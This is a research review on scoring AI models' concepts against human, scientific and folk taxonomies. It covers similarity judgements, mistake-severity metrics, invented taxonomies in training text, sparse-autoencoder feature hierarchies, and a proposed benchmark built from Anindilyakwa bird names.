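An example shows how the new method can reproduce this. Suppose each object is represented by two numbers, the first for animals and the second for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). The cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If using the deer as context doubles the weight on animals and halves the weight on vehicles, the cart's similarity to the canoe falls to 0.4 and its similarity to the dog rises to 1.2, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. In the real method, a network learns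 from the context picture which directions in the representation to emphasise.

Accounting for context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a similar model that ignored it. The improvement appeared in all three vision models tested and in their AligNet versions. Some of the models' disagreement with people may therefore come from using a fixed table of distances rather than from knowledge the models lack.

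### Is there an average person to match?

The noise ceiling treats every disagreement between people as noise. But when Hebart and colleagues showed workers the same triplet twice, the workers gave the same answer about 86% of the time, far above the ceiling of about 68%. If everyone had the same probabilities of choosing each object and chose afresh each time, the repeat rate couldn't exceed the ceiling. In the canoe example, it would be 46%, below the ceiling of 60%. The workers' repeat rate was probably higher both because people differ from one another in stable ways and because they remembered their first answers, which they had given as few as 16 triplets earlier.

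Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the stable differences between people's concepts. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each one an animal or a politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and then answered them all again. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

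A program then sorted the people into groups, with a bias towards the fewest groups that would explain the answers. It assumed that two members of a group would agree 88% of the time, the rate at which people repeated their own answers. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. Marti and colleagues then used a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that the population has at least ten to thirty versions of a common noun's meaning. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as whether a seal is graceful, gave similar counts.

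The number of versions depends on how finely one divides people into groups. The researchers point out that more questions would probably reveal more versions. But if memory made people look too consistent, the program would have required too much agreement within a group and counted too many versions.

The chance that two people share a version of a concept is more informative than the number of versions, because a few versions may be much more common than the rest. If 83% of people held one version of "finch", two random people would share it about 69% of the time, however many rare versions there were. The estimated chance ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. Participants typically expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did.

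The paper reports average agreement between people as 50%, with a range of 33% to 62%, and interprets this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But with only two possible answers, random pairs from a large group must agree at least about half the time, so 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement.

### What averaging hides

When groups of people consistently differ in their judgements, pooling them lowers the noise ceiling and makes a real difference look like noise. Suppose 60% of people always put a bat with a mouse and the other 40% always put it with a sparrow. The ceiling for the whole population is 60%, although everyone is consistent. Within either group it is 100%, and a model given each person's group could predict every answer.

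Averaging people's distance tables before comparing them with a model has the opposite effect. If two people's tables correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of n people should correlate at:

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.2 and n = 20, the result is 0.83, so the averages are stable and the ceiling is high even though individuals agree only weakly. In the bat example, both averages would put the bat somewhere between the mouse and the sparrow, where no individual puts it. A model could match the average almost perfectly without resembling any one person.

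Cultural consensus analysis can detect such groups if the same people answer the same questions. The THINGS workers made about 380 choices each on average, mostly about different triplets, so the method would be hard to apply to most of the data. *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026), a newer public benchmark, has a related problem. It asked 115 volunteers which of two pairs of words or pictures was more similar, and found only partial agreement between their answers and those of 12 embedding models. *Aligned Machine* interprets disagreement among the volunteers as genuine diversity, but each volunteer took part once and saw no pair twice, so the data can't separate different opinions from inconsistent answers.

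### Do models vary as people do?

A model could match people's average judgement and still fail to reproduce how much their judgements differ. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) simulated populations with ten language models. They varied the randomness of the answers and the prompts, some of which described imaginary people by age, home town and job. The models formed five pairs, in which one model had been given extra training on human or AI preferences, often called alignment training, and the other had not.

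In the first task, the simulated people chose colours for 199 words. The diversity measure compared how much the colours varied between people with how much they varied when one person answered twice. Real people scored 15.82, and no simulated population scored as high. Alignment training generally reduced diversity further. Unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased diversity more than the descriptions of imaginary people did, which suggests the descriptions did little to create different points of view.

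The second task used Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians. A few models without alignment training reached the human level, but most fell short, and alignment training again tended to reduce diversity. The human level is uncertain, however. Murthy and colleagues describe it as the probability that a population holds more than one version of a concept, and give 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, but Marti and colleagues put that probability close to 1 for every word. The comparison between models with and without alignment training is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the human figure.

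Each of the ten models had only 7 billion parameters, and today's leading models may behave differently. The result is compatible with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning brings models closer to the average human embedding, because training could move a model's typical answer towards the average while making its other answers rarer. Measuring both effects in the same current models would show whether models that match the average better also reproduce less of the variety in how people group things.

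## Does the choice of classification change the verdict on a model?

Changing the classification can change the verdict on a model, but few researchers have tested this directly by scoring the same model against two or more classifications of the same things. Elhamod and colleagues did so with fish. Their model, Phylo-NN, tied with a rival on body measurements but beat it on the phylogeny. In Imel and Zaslavsky's colour experiment, two models that matched English speakers poorly had categories that looked more like those of Mayoruna. Two standards can also agree. When Chen and colleagues trained image models on brain scans, the models moved closer to both WordNet and people's odd-one-out choices.

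### How far apart can two scores be?

The more closely two classifications agree, the less a model's score can change when a researcher swaps one for the other. Suppose a model's distances correlate with those in classification A at r, and the distances in A correlate with those in classification B at s. The model's correlation with B must then lie in this range:

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Wilson and Kemp's bird data provide realistic values of s. For the 190 species in their Anindilyakwa data, distances in the 1974 checklist correlated at 0.96 with those in the 2023 checklist, at 0.77 with those in the phylogeny and at 0.33 with those based on body measurements. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models that score 0.4 and 0.9 against the 1974 checklist.

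| Second classification | Possible scores if the first is 0.4 | Possible scores if the first is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 checklist | 0.13 to 0.64 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Phylogeny | −0.28 to 0.89 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| Body measurements | −0.73 to 1.00 | −0.11 to 0.71 |

A model that scores 0.4 against one classification, about what Qin and colleagues' language models scored against WordNet, could get almost any score against another. Even against two editions of the same checklist, one model could score 0.4 and 0.13. These are mathematical limits, and real models probably fall well within them, but a modest score against one classification is a poor guide to scores against the others.

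### Fewer mistakes or milder ones?

Shi and colleagues changed the classification for 75 image models, 36 trained on ImageNet's labels and 39 on images paired with text. They wanted to predict each model's accuracy on unfamiliar images from the mistakes it made on ordinary ones.

ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet labels, correctly classifies 73.3% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 57.9% for a CLIP model with a similar image network. But ResNet50's mistakes are further from the correct labels in WordNet. They have an average lowest common ancestor (LCA) distance of 6.539, while CLIP's average 6.327.

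The study measures a category's position by its information content, so the distance between the right answer and the model's answer is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ImageNet classes under the lowest category that contains both. A distance of 3 means that this category has eight classes, and the maximum, just under 10, means that it has all 1,000. The averages for ResNet50 and CLIP correspond to categories of about 93 and 80 classes, so the difference is modest.

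The CLIP model did better on most of the harder images. It scored 39.8% against ResNet50's 31.6% on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, and 21.8% against 1.8% on ImageNet-A. The second comparison is unfair to ResNet50, because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet50 had got wrong.

The way Shi and colleagues average the distances may also make CLIP look better than it is. They include only a model's wrong answers, and *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this kind of average can improve when a model makes extra mistakes. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes at a distance of 8, and another makes the same ten plus ten more at a distance of 2. The averages are 8 and 5, so the second model looks better even though it does no better on any image.

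If the average covers every photograph, with correct answers counted as a distance of 0, ResNet50 scores 0.267 × 6.539 = 1.75 and CLIP scores 0.421 × 6.327 = 2.66. ResNet50 now has the better score. The published figures are also consistent with CLIP making all of ResNet50's mistakes, plus others at an average distance of 5.96.

This reversal has happened in practice. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) describes a network that learned to give some credit to species near the right one in a biological taxonomy. Its mistakes were closer to the right species than those of a network trained in the ordinary way, with an average distance of 2.10 instead of 2.43, but its error rate was 56% instead of 44%. Because it made more mistakes, its average distance over all images, counting correct answers as zero, was higher, at 1.16 instead of 1.07.

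The same issue affects current models. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on biological images, and the model with the mildest mistakes ranked only 12th for accuracy. The researchers therefore chose not to rank models by the severity of their mistakes alone.

### Replacing WordNet with a machine's tree

Shi and colleagues tested whether their results depended on WordNet by building a replacement classification from each of the 75 models. They averaged a model's features over the photographs in each ImageNet class, which gave one point per class. A clustering program divided the 1,000 points into 2 groups, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 512. Two classes counted as close if they still shared a group when the groups were small.

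The researchers used each of these trees to measure the mistakes of all 75 models. The table shows how strongly accuracy on five other sets of images correlated with three scores from ordinary ImageNet photographs: accuracy, distance in WordNet and distance in the machine-made trees. The correlations are absolute values.

| Other images | ImageNet accuracy | WordNet distance | Machine trees, average | Machine trees, range |
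|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs) | 0.980 | 0.582 | 0.815 | 0.721 to 0.863 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.275 | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.715 to 0.829 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.140 | 0.883 | 0.712 | 0.646 to 0.780 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.094 | 0.839 | 0.662 | 0.577 to 0.717 |
| ObjectNet | 0.522 | 0.956 | 0.930 | 0.890 to 0.952 |

Shi and colleagues call the measure robust to the choice of taxonomy. This is fair in that it hardly matters which model supplies the tree, and even with the worst tree, the measure predicts accuracy on the four harder sets much better than ImageNet accuracy does.

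But replacing WordNet with a machine-made tree does change the results. On all four harder sets, the best of the 75 trees does worse than WordNet. On ImageNet-v2, whose photographs closely resemble the originals, all 75 do better than WordNet. On ImageNet-A, WordNet distance accounts for about 70% of the variation in accuracy, while distance in a typical machine-made tree accounts for about 44%. From that result alone, a researcher would probably not call the measure robust.

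All five correlations also move closer to those for ImageNet accuracy. This may be because an accurate model's remaining mistakes are mostly between classes that look alike. A tree built from image features puts those classes close together, so distances in the tree may largely repeat what accuracy already measures.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The clustering program worked separately at each level, so small groups did not have to fit inside larger ones, as they must in a taxonomy. The researchers measured distance by level in the machine trees and by information content in WordNet, so part of the change may come from using different distance measures. They also report correlations across models instead of how each tree ranks the models, so it is unclear whether ResNet50's mistakes would still be more distant than CLIP's in a machine tree.

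WordNet's advantage over accuracy also comes mostly from putting models that learned from text and models that learned from labels on a common scale. Within each group, ImageNet accuracy predicts ObjectNet results about as well as WordNet distance does (0.972 and 0.968 for text, 0.949 and 0.953 for labels).

### Does the tree need to be human?

On ObjectNet, machine-made trees do nearly as well as WordNet, so WordNet's human origin can't be the main reason the measure works there. A model that relies on stable features such as shape might confuse an ostrich with a crane rather than a lion, and both WordNet and a machine-made tree would count that as a mild mistake. So if a model's wrong answers are close to the right ones in WordNet, that is only weak evidence that it shares people's concepts.

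Still, the machine trees depend partly on human categories. The 1,000 classes came from WordNet, people had labelled the photographs, and the models had learned from those labels or from text that people wrote. The clustering program only grouped the classes.

A tree apparently has to reflect visible similarities before a network can learn to make mild mistakes by its standard. *Making Better Mistakes* shuffled the positions in a taxonomy of living things, then trained and scored networks on the result. These networks' mistakes were much farther from the correct species in the shuffled tree than other networks' mistakes had been in the real one, even though some of the networks using the shuffled tree named the species more accurately.

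The best tree can also depend on the test. Shi and colleagues used WordNet and four machine trees to train the last layer of a small network. WordNet gave the biggest improvement on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, but the smallest on ImageNet-A, where accuracy stayed around 1% to 2% with every tree.

### Correcting the answer key

Researchers sometimes change the classification before they score any models. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) replaces WordNet's hierarchy with a three-level version because some classes sit much deeper than others. In a separate test on 120 kinds of mammal, the researchers kept the original structure but judged it less suitable for scoring models level by level.

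Other changes affect which answers are right. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) checked WordNet using Wikipedia and GPT-4o. It moved the indigo bunting from the finches to the cardinal family and deleted "tusker", an informal word for an elephant, which WordNet had placed directly under "mammal". A model that called an indigo bunting a finch would be right by the original WordNet and wrong by the corrected one. Using GPT-4o also meant that other language models were judged against answers that a language model had helped determine.

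Publishing scores against both versions would help, but the raw numbers might be hard to compare. *Hier-COS* (2025) points out that scores based on lowest common ancestors are difficult to interpret across different trees. Adding levels to a tree can alone increase the distance assigned to the same mistake from two steps to four.

### Eight invented things

These experiments don't show how a model comes to organise things one way rather than another, because the researchers didn't control all of the models' training data. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a taxonomy and adding it to the training text of language models.

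One experiment used eight invented things, such as "bisder" and "ruper", arranged in a tree with three levels of two-way splits. Each branching point had two invented properties, which everything below it inherited. Two things in the same smallest category shared six properties, and more distant pairs shared four or two. The text consisted of sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" and never mentioned a category, so a model could discover the tree only from which things shared properties.

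The researchers further trained two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for 5,000 steps. The invented sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the training text, and the rest came from each model's usual training data.

The test was a form of category-based induction. Suppose "bisder" and "ruper" belong to the same smallest category. The models learned that bisder had an extra property, P, but never saw P paired with ruper. Each of the six things outside this category had an extra property of its own, C₁ to C₆. A model that had learned the categories should find P more likely for ruper than the other six properties. Sobotka and colleagues call the difference the induction advantage:

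induction advantage = log p(P | ruper) − average of log p(Cᵢ | ruper)

If a model gave P a probability of 4% and each of the others 1%, the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.39. A model with no preference would score 0. The researchers averaged this advantage over 12 sentence patterns, 10 of which had not appeared in training.

The models extended properties along the hidden tree. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the advantage disappeared, so the models had not simply guessed the categories from the names. Once the supporting text stopped, both the memorised facts and the generalisation faded within a few hundred steps.

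The tree also appeared in the models' representations. A clustering program recovered it perfectly from an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and almost perfectly from a smaller Pythia model. It could not do so before the models were given the invented text. The program always produces a balanced tree of the right shape, which makes the task easier. But there are 315 ways to arrange eight things in such a tree, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

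Models that had already been trained on more ordinary text generalised more strongly, but larger models generalised less than smaller ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts quickly, which makes learning categories less necessary. In the Pythia family, the larger models did memorise faster. Two models trained on identical text could therefore get different scores against the same taxonomy.

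### Can one model have two taxonomies?

Next, the researchers trained models on one tree, then on a second that put the same eight names into different categories. The models gradually stopped generalising along the first tree. They also learned the second tree less well than models not trained on the first.

The first taxonomy might have disappeared even without the second. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the second erased the first, but the text supporting the first had stopped when the second began, and their other experiment showed that stopping the text is enough to make a taxonomy fade. The fact that the model learned the second taxonomy less well is better evidence of a conflict, and it suggests that some trace of the first remained.

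Biology textbooks, cookery books and hunting stories group animals differently, and a model may learn from all of them together. The experiment instead switched the training text from one taxonomy to another. Because it didn't mix text from both, it can't show whether a model would keep two taxonomies, blend them or adopt the more common one.

A prompt could also override what a model had learned. The researchers trained two models with about 1 billion parameters to treat thing A as closer to thing B than to thing C. They then wrote prompts whose examples grouped A with C. With more examples, the models became more likely to extend a new property to C than to B.

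This shows that a model can follow a taxonomy given in the prompt, not that it had already stored that taxonomy. Some other evidence suggests that models do store more than one. GPT-4 divided colours differently depending on the language of the question, even though the question didn't explain how speakers of that language divide them.

Even one fixed set of representations can match different classifications in different places, as the clusters in Sun's bird network do, and a single score can't capture this variation. A language model might also extend a property from whales to bats after a passage on anatomy, but to tuna after a passage on fishing. There would then be no single answer to whether it classifies whales as people do.

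### Whose texts did the model learn from?

The invented taxonomy had no basis in nature or in any community's way of life, but the models learned it because the text supported it. This suggests that how well a language model matches a classification partly reflects whose texts it learned from. A model that groups whales with bats may have learned to do so from people who had studied biology, and it might have grouped whales with fish if most of its text had come from people who group them that way.

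Scientific classification appears in many texts, including encyclopedias, field guides and research papers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025), models placed species in the scientific taxonomy with 94.9% accuracy. They gave the right conservation status for only 27.2%, less than the 32.2% they would have got by always choosing the most common status. The tasks differ in more than how often the answers appear in print, so the gap is only weak evidence that models do better when answers appear more often. But models clearly know scientific taxonomy well, and they have much less text from which to learn how Anindilyakwa speakers group birds.

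The evidence is limited because real taxonomies are larger and less regular than a tree of eight invented things, and they contain exceptions. The invented facts also appeared in every batch of training text, much more often than most facts about rare animals would. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier taxonomy to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they haven't tested this. The argument also applies less well to image models, which can learn that swifts resemble swallows without any text about either.

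### The missing comparison

A direct test would score an AI model against a folk taxonomy that anthropologists have documented. Searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no study that does this for plants or animals, though they may have missed one, particularly among studies of image models.

Some studies come close to testing this. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) tests models on classifications of places, languages, diseases and living things, among others, but doesn't compare rival classifications of the same things. Wilson and Kemp have both the folk names and several rival standards, but they used them to study people, not to score an AI model.

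Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built a test of cultural knowledge from indigenous sources and had native speakers check it. Asking questions in Igbo mainly made the models' language worse, and it improved cultural knowledge scores for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The test doesn't cover the grouping of plants and animals, but its results suggest that a model might score badly against an Igbo taxonomy because it handles the language poorly, even if it knew the categories.

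No direct test exists, so several conclusions about models and folk taxonomies rest on indirect evidence. The idea that image models fit folk categories better than they fit a phylogeny comes largely from where Sun's network placed birds such as swifts and buttonquails. The idea that language models favour scientific or English categories over Anindilyakwa ones is inferred from how the models learned about eight invented things. No one has shown that a folk taxonomy would reverse the ranking of two real models. The four-animal example shows only that a folk taxonomy could change a model's score, and the changes in ranking among Phylo-NN and its rivals involved body measurements and a phylogeny rather than a folk taxonomy.

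## What should interpretability benchmarks take from the study of folk taxonomies?

No one seems to have scored a model against a documented folk taxonomy, but interpretability researchers already describe features inside models as human concepts. They usually justify the description with a list of labels, a label written by another model, or a taxonomy. All three methods can reject a category that people use. Anthropologists' experience recording categories suggests better tests, and they have collected enough bird names to try one.

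### When does a feature count as a concept?

The oldest method matches features to a list. Network Dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, compared the parts of an image that activated a unit with regions that people had labelled, such as lamps or grass. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies a similar method to Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of the 82,525 active features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found in it, 52.4% significantly matched an entry in at least one of five biological databases. The rest could be noise or represent biology that the databases leave out.

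Other researchers have a program write the labels, but these labels can be wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report that an automatic method gave the label "asheville" to a feature that responds mainly to birds flying against open sky. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* that automated interpretability scores can mislead, especially for abstract features.

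A third method looks up the things that activate a feature in a taxonomy and checks how close together they are.

Suppose a feature responded to birds, bats and most insects, but to no other animals. It would closely match *wurrajija*, an everyday category in Anindilyakwa. But a list of English categories would probably have no entry for it, and a labelling program might call it "flying things" or incoherent. It would also seem very unspecific in a scientific taxonomy, because the only groups that contain both birds and insects are very broad.

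### Features sized by kingdom and class

An experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret a match with a taxonomy. It used a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct each input from a small group of features, then from larger groups that contain the smaller ones. This encourages the smallest group to represent general things.

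The researchers trained the SAE on representations of photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of living things. They chose the group sizes to match the number of categories at each rank in iNaturalist's taxonomy. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most, found the lowest common ancestor of every pair, and averaged the depths of those ancestors.

| Rank that set the group size | Features in the group | Depth of that rank | Average depth of features |
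|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 3 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Phylum | 16 | 2 | 2.92 |
| Class | 69 | 3 | 3.85 |
| Order | 359 | 4 | 3.86 |
| Family | 1,536 | 5 | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues point out that depth correlates with group level and suggest that the SAE's hierarchy "can be aligned with human-defined hierarchy", but the match is weak. If each group corresponded to one rank in the human hierarchy, average depth would rise by 1 from each group to the next. A fitted line rises by only about 0.24 per group, and average depth falls from the first group to the second. The rank correlation between group and depth is still 0.9, which greatly overstates the match.

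Only the group sizes came from the taxonomy, so nothing in training showed the SAE which species belong together. Later groups in a Matryoshka SAE tend to hold narrower features anyway, and the experiment did not compare depths for other group sizes.

The average can also hide what a feature responds to. Suppose eight of a feature's images show mallards and the other eight show white oaks. The 56 same-species pairs have a depth of 7, and the 64 mixed pairs have a depth of 0 because the two species belong to different kingdoms. The average depth is 3.27, which suggests that the feature represents a group between a class and an order, even though it responds to mallards and white oaks.

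### Training on the answer key

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, trained features to fit a taxonomy. Their animal tree has 18 animals, six classes such as mammal and insect, and two top categories, vertebrate and invertebrate. It comes from the English part of ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They stacked three SAEs, one for each level, and reserved a feature for every category. When the lowest SAE detects a cow, training pushes the next one to activate "mammal" and the top one to activate "vertebrate".

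After training, the middle SAE chose the right class for 86.9% of questions about the 18 animals. This mainly shows that the training worked. On a second tree, made of biographical facts, the score fell to chance without the part of training that enforced the taxonomy. The researchers had also fine-tuned the language model, GPT-2 small, on the tree's "is a kind of" links before they trained the SAEs.

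A better test used 24 animals that the SAEs had not seen in training. The middle SAE placed them in the right class 63.9% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the best-matching features of ordinary SAEs and 16.7% for guessing. It almost always placed half of the animals correctly, but it often misplaced others, including the sparrow and the owl, which are not unusual birds.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether editing the features changed the model's answers. For example, replacing "cow" with "eagle" in a question about what covers a cow's body should produce the answer "feathers". Swaps between animals worked 43.6% of the time, compared with 40.5% for ordinary SAEs. Swaps between classes worked 27.6% of the time, compared with 25.5%, a gap smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The advantage was much larger on the biographical tree. For animals, fitting the taxonomy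 made the features easier to read but hardly improved control over the model.

The tree lists the bat as a mammal. If the researchers had put it with the birds, as the Itza' do, the SAEs would probably have learned that too. One could test whether a taxonomy suits the model by training the same system on several rival trees and a scrambled one, then comparing the results on unseen animals. Guo and colleagues tested only English and trees with at most 18 items at the lowest level, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a full folk taxonomy.

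### Making a list by hand

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) avoided WordNet's hierarchy because they considered many of its links unintuitive, citing criticisms by Gangemi and colleagues. They chose their own ten broad categories with four members each, such as "animal" with cat, dog, cheetah and horse.

Their method, later named ExpertLens, looks for "expert" neurons, whose activation distinguishes sentences about a concept from other sentences. In a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all four animals were also experts on "animal". For the other nine categories, this overlap ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. When the researchers mismatched the categories and members, it was about 8% or less.

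The lists use words that people say, which is an improvement on "placental" and "chordate". But all four animals are four-legged mammals, so the shared neurons might represent "mammal", or "animal" in its narrow English sense. Adding a sparrow, a salmon and an ant would help separate these possibilities. The lists also reflect the researchers' own intuitions, since nobody else made or checked them. WordNet still had some influence, because the prompts that generated the sentences included its definitions.

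ExpertLens also shows that how researchers measure a model can matter as much as the reference they choose. Overlap between expert neurons correlated with people's similarity ratings at up to 0.79, close to the 0.84 agreement between people. Distances between single-word representations from the same family of models reached a correlation of at most 0.25.

### The bird feature that ignores owls

A "bird" feature can fail to activate on owls even when the model treats owls as birds. This problem, called feature absorption, arises because a sparse autoencoder can use only a few features at a time.

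Suppose the direction for "bird" is (1, 0) and the direction for what distinguishes owls from other birds is (0, 1), so an owl is (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct the owl from a "bird" feature and an owl-specific one. But a single "owl" feature pointing along (1, 1) can reconstruct it alone, which leaves room for another feature to be active. Training therefore favours an "owl" feature that includes the bird direction, and the "bird" feature activates for sparrows and ducks but not owls. A researcher who looked only at the "bird" feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent owls as birds.

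Absorption could also look like a real cultural exception. If a "bird" feature didn't activate on cassowaries, it might seem to match the Kalam classification, which doesn't count them as birds. A researcher could tell the difference by checking whether the model's "cassowary" feature points partly along the "bird" direction. If it does, absorption is the more likely explanation.

Muchane and colleagues tried to prevent absorption with an SAE in which a narrower feature can be active only when its parent is. They trained it on a language model and tested whether single features could detect the first letter of a word. Their design showed less absorption than a standard SAE.

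The evidence that the features form a meaningful hierarchy comes mainly from selected examples, such as "divorce" under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area". These associations are sensible, but divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area, so a benchmark that counts any such link as hierarchical is not testing for a taxonomy.

### Judging a hierarchy without an answer key

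Grandien and colleagues proposed a way to judge SAE hierarchies without a correct tree to compare them with. They set out requirements for single features, for the structure of the hierarchy, and for which features are active together. In the table, a parent is a broader feature, such as "bird", and a child is a narrower one, such as "owl".

| Level | Requirement | How the researchers measure it |
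|---|---|---|
| Feature | Responds to one understandable thing | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| Structure | A child is narrower than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Structure | Children of one parent are related | Similarity between their typical images |
| Activity | An active child has an active parent | Share of the child's images that also activate the parent |
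| Activity | The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of images where this holds when both are active |
| Activity | An active parent often has an active child | Share of the parent's images that activate any child |
| Activity | Parent and child rise and fall together | Spearman correlation with the most active child |

The last requirement detects what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Suppose the "owl" feature has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images, and its parent, "bird", has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1. "Bird" is active whenever "owl" is, but their correlation is −1 because "bird" weakens as "owl" strengthens.

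The study compared six types of SAE on representations from three image encoders. It built hierarchies by linking two features if the broader one was active in at least 90% of the cases where the narrower one was, giving more weight to strong activations. This rule leaves out most pairs affected by ordinary, "hard" absorption, so the hierarchies may look better than the full set of features.

About a third of the 6,144 features in a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) applied to representations from the image model CLIP were in a hierarchy, nearly all of them on two levels. Only one type of SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with nested limits on how many features can be active, had a much deeper hierarchy, with 1,147 of its 3,341 linked features on the third level or below. But about 1,700 of its features were active on largely the same images as a sibling, so some of the extra depth probably comes from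 near-duplicates.

Soft absorption occurred in every type of SAE that produced a usable hierarchy. Muchane and colleagues' design kept parent and child features active together, as intended. But when Grandien and colleagues trained it on images, the child features were usually less specific than their parents, so forcing features into a hierarchy did not make the hierarchy meaningful.

Some of the groupings look surprisingly human. One hierarchy put angels with birds, presumably because of their wings and feathers. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute the "pool" grouping to the English captions CLIP learned from, and a model trained in another language might not group these things together.

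### What the measures still assume

The method assumes that categories nest strictly, though it doesn't need a correct taxonomic tree. The folk generic "willow" doesn't fit this assumption, because it includes both trees and bushes. If 70% of willow photographs activated "tree" and 30% activated "bush", the 90% rule would give "willow" neither parent. A feature can have several parents, but each must be active almost every time the feature is.

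It also relies on a computer's measure of similarity. When Pach and colleagues asked 71 online workers which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, the majority choice agreed with the measure 79% of the time. This result supports using the measure to judge single features, but not to decide whether bats belong with birds.

Grandien and colleagues checked their structural measures against ImageNet's hierarchy, which comes from WordNet. In 94% of links, the narrower category's images were more alike than the broader one's. But many other hierarchies would probably pass too. If a category is split into equal parts, the parts' average similarity score can never be lower than the whole's. A category of birds and bats would pass easily, because birds resemble one another more than they resemble bats. The researchers accept that their measures can't fully show whether a hierarchy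 is meaningful to people, and they recommend human inspection as well.

### Lessons from fieldwork

Benchmarks should report results separately for each level of a taxonomy, including folk generics such as "oak" and "duck". Folk taxonomies match scientific ones best at that level, and both the Itza' and the Michigan students became much less willing to generalise above it. A single average across levels would hide the difference if a model handled oaks well and trees badly. Feature absorption makes separate results even more important, since features for white oaks and red oaks could keep the general oak feature from activating.

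Researchers also need to know whose categories they are using and whether those people agree. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared models with ratings of 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft to hard, from 1,750 people chosen to resemble the US population. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. Describing the sample this clearly lets readers judge how far the results apply. A consensus test before averaging would also show whether the averages represent a shared view or hide opposite preferences, as an average did among Chicago's tree experts.

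A benchmark should also include the exact instructions, because the Itza' sorted animals differently when asked which were "similar" than when asked which "go together by nature". Researchers could give a language model both wordings, in the speakers' own language where possible, and report the results separately.

Some communities use more than one classification. The commercial fishermen used similarity to reason about an unknown property but the food chain to reason about a disease, so a benchmark should accept different groupings for different purposes. It should specify those groupings in advance, because if researchers try five independent classifications at the usual 5% significance level, a meaningless feature has a 23% chance of matching at least one.

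Finally, a benchmark should test what a model infers from its categories, because the way the landscapers sorted trees was a poor guide to how they reasoned about new properties. A researcher could tell a language model that white oaks catch an invented disease, then ask about red oaks, maples and pines. If the model readily extends the disease to red oaks but not to maples or pines, the researcher could suppress its "oak" feature and repeat the questions. If the difference disappears, the model was probably using that feature in its inference.

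### A benchmark from bird names

A first benchmark could use Wilson and Kemp's data, so it would need no new fieldwork. The task would be to predict whether two birds share a folk name, using both the model's distance between them and the distances Wilson and Kemp already used.

For an image model, a researcher would collect photographs of each species, average their representations and calculate the cosine distance for every pair of species. The photographs should include both sexes and exclude skeletons and paintings, which distorted Sun's bird network. To test an SAE, the researcher could instead base the distance on how many active features two species have in common. The prediction would come from a logistic regression:

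log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂G + b₃B + b₄M

Here p is the probability that two birds share a name, and C, G, B and M are the distances between them in the checklist, the phylogeny, the body measurements and the model. The b values are weights that the regression estimates. Fitting the regression with and without M shows whether the model's distances improve the prediction of shared names beyond the other three.

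The researcher should test the regression on birds left out of the fitting, because pairs that share a bird are not independent. Setting aside 38 of the 190 Anindilyakwa species leaves 11,476 pairs for fitting and 703 for testing. The other 5,776 pairs contain one bird from each set, so the researcher would drop them.

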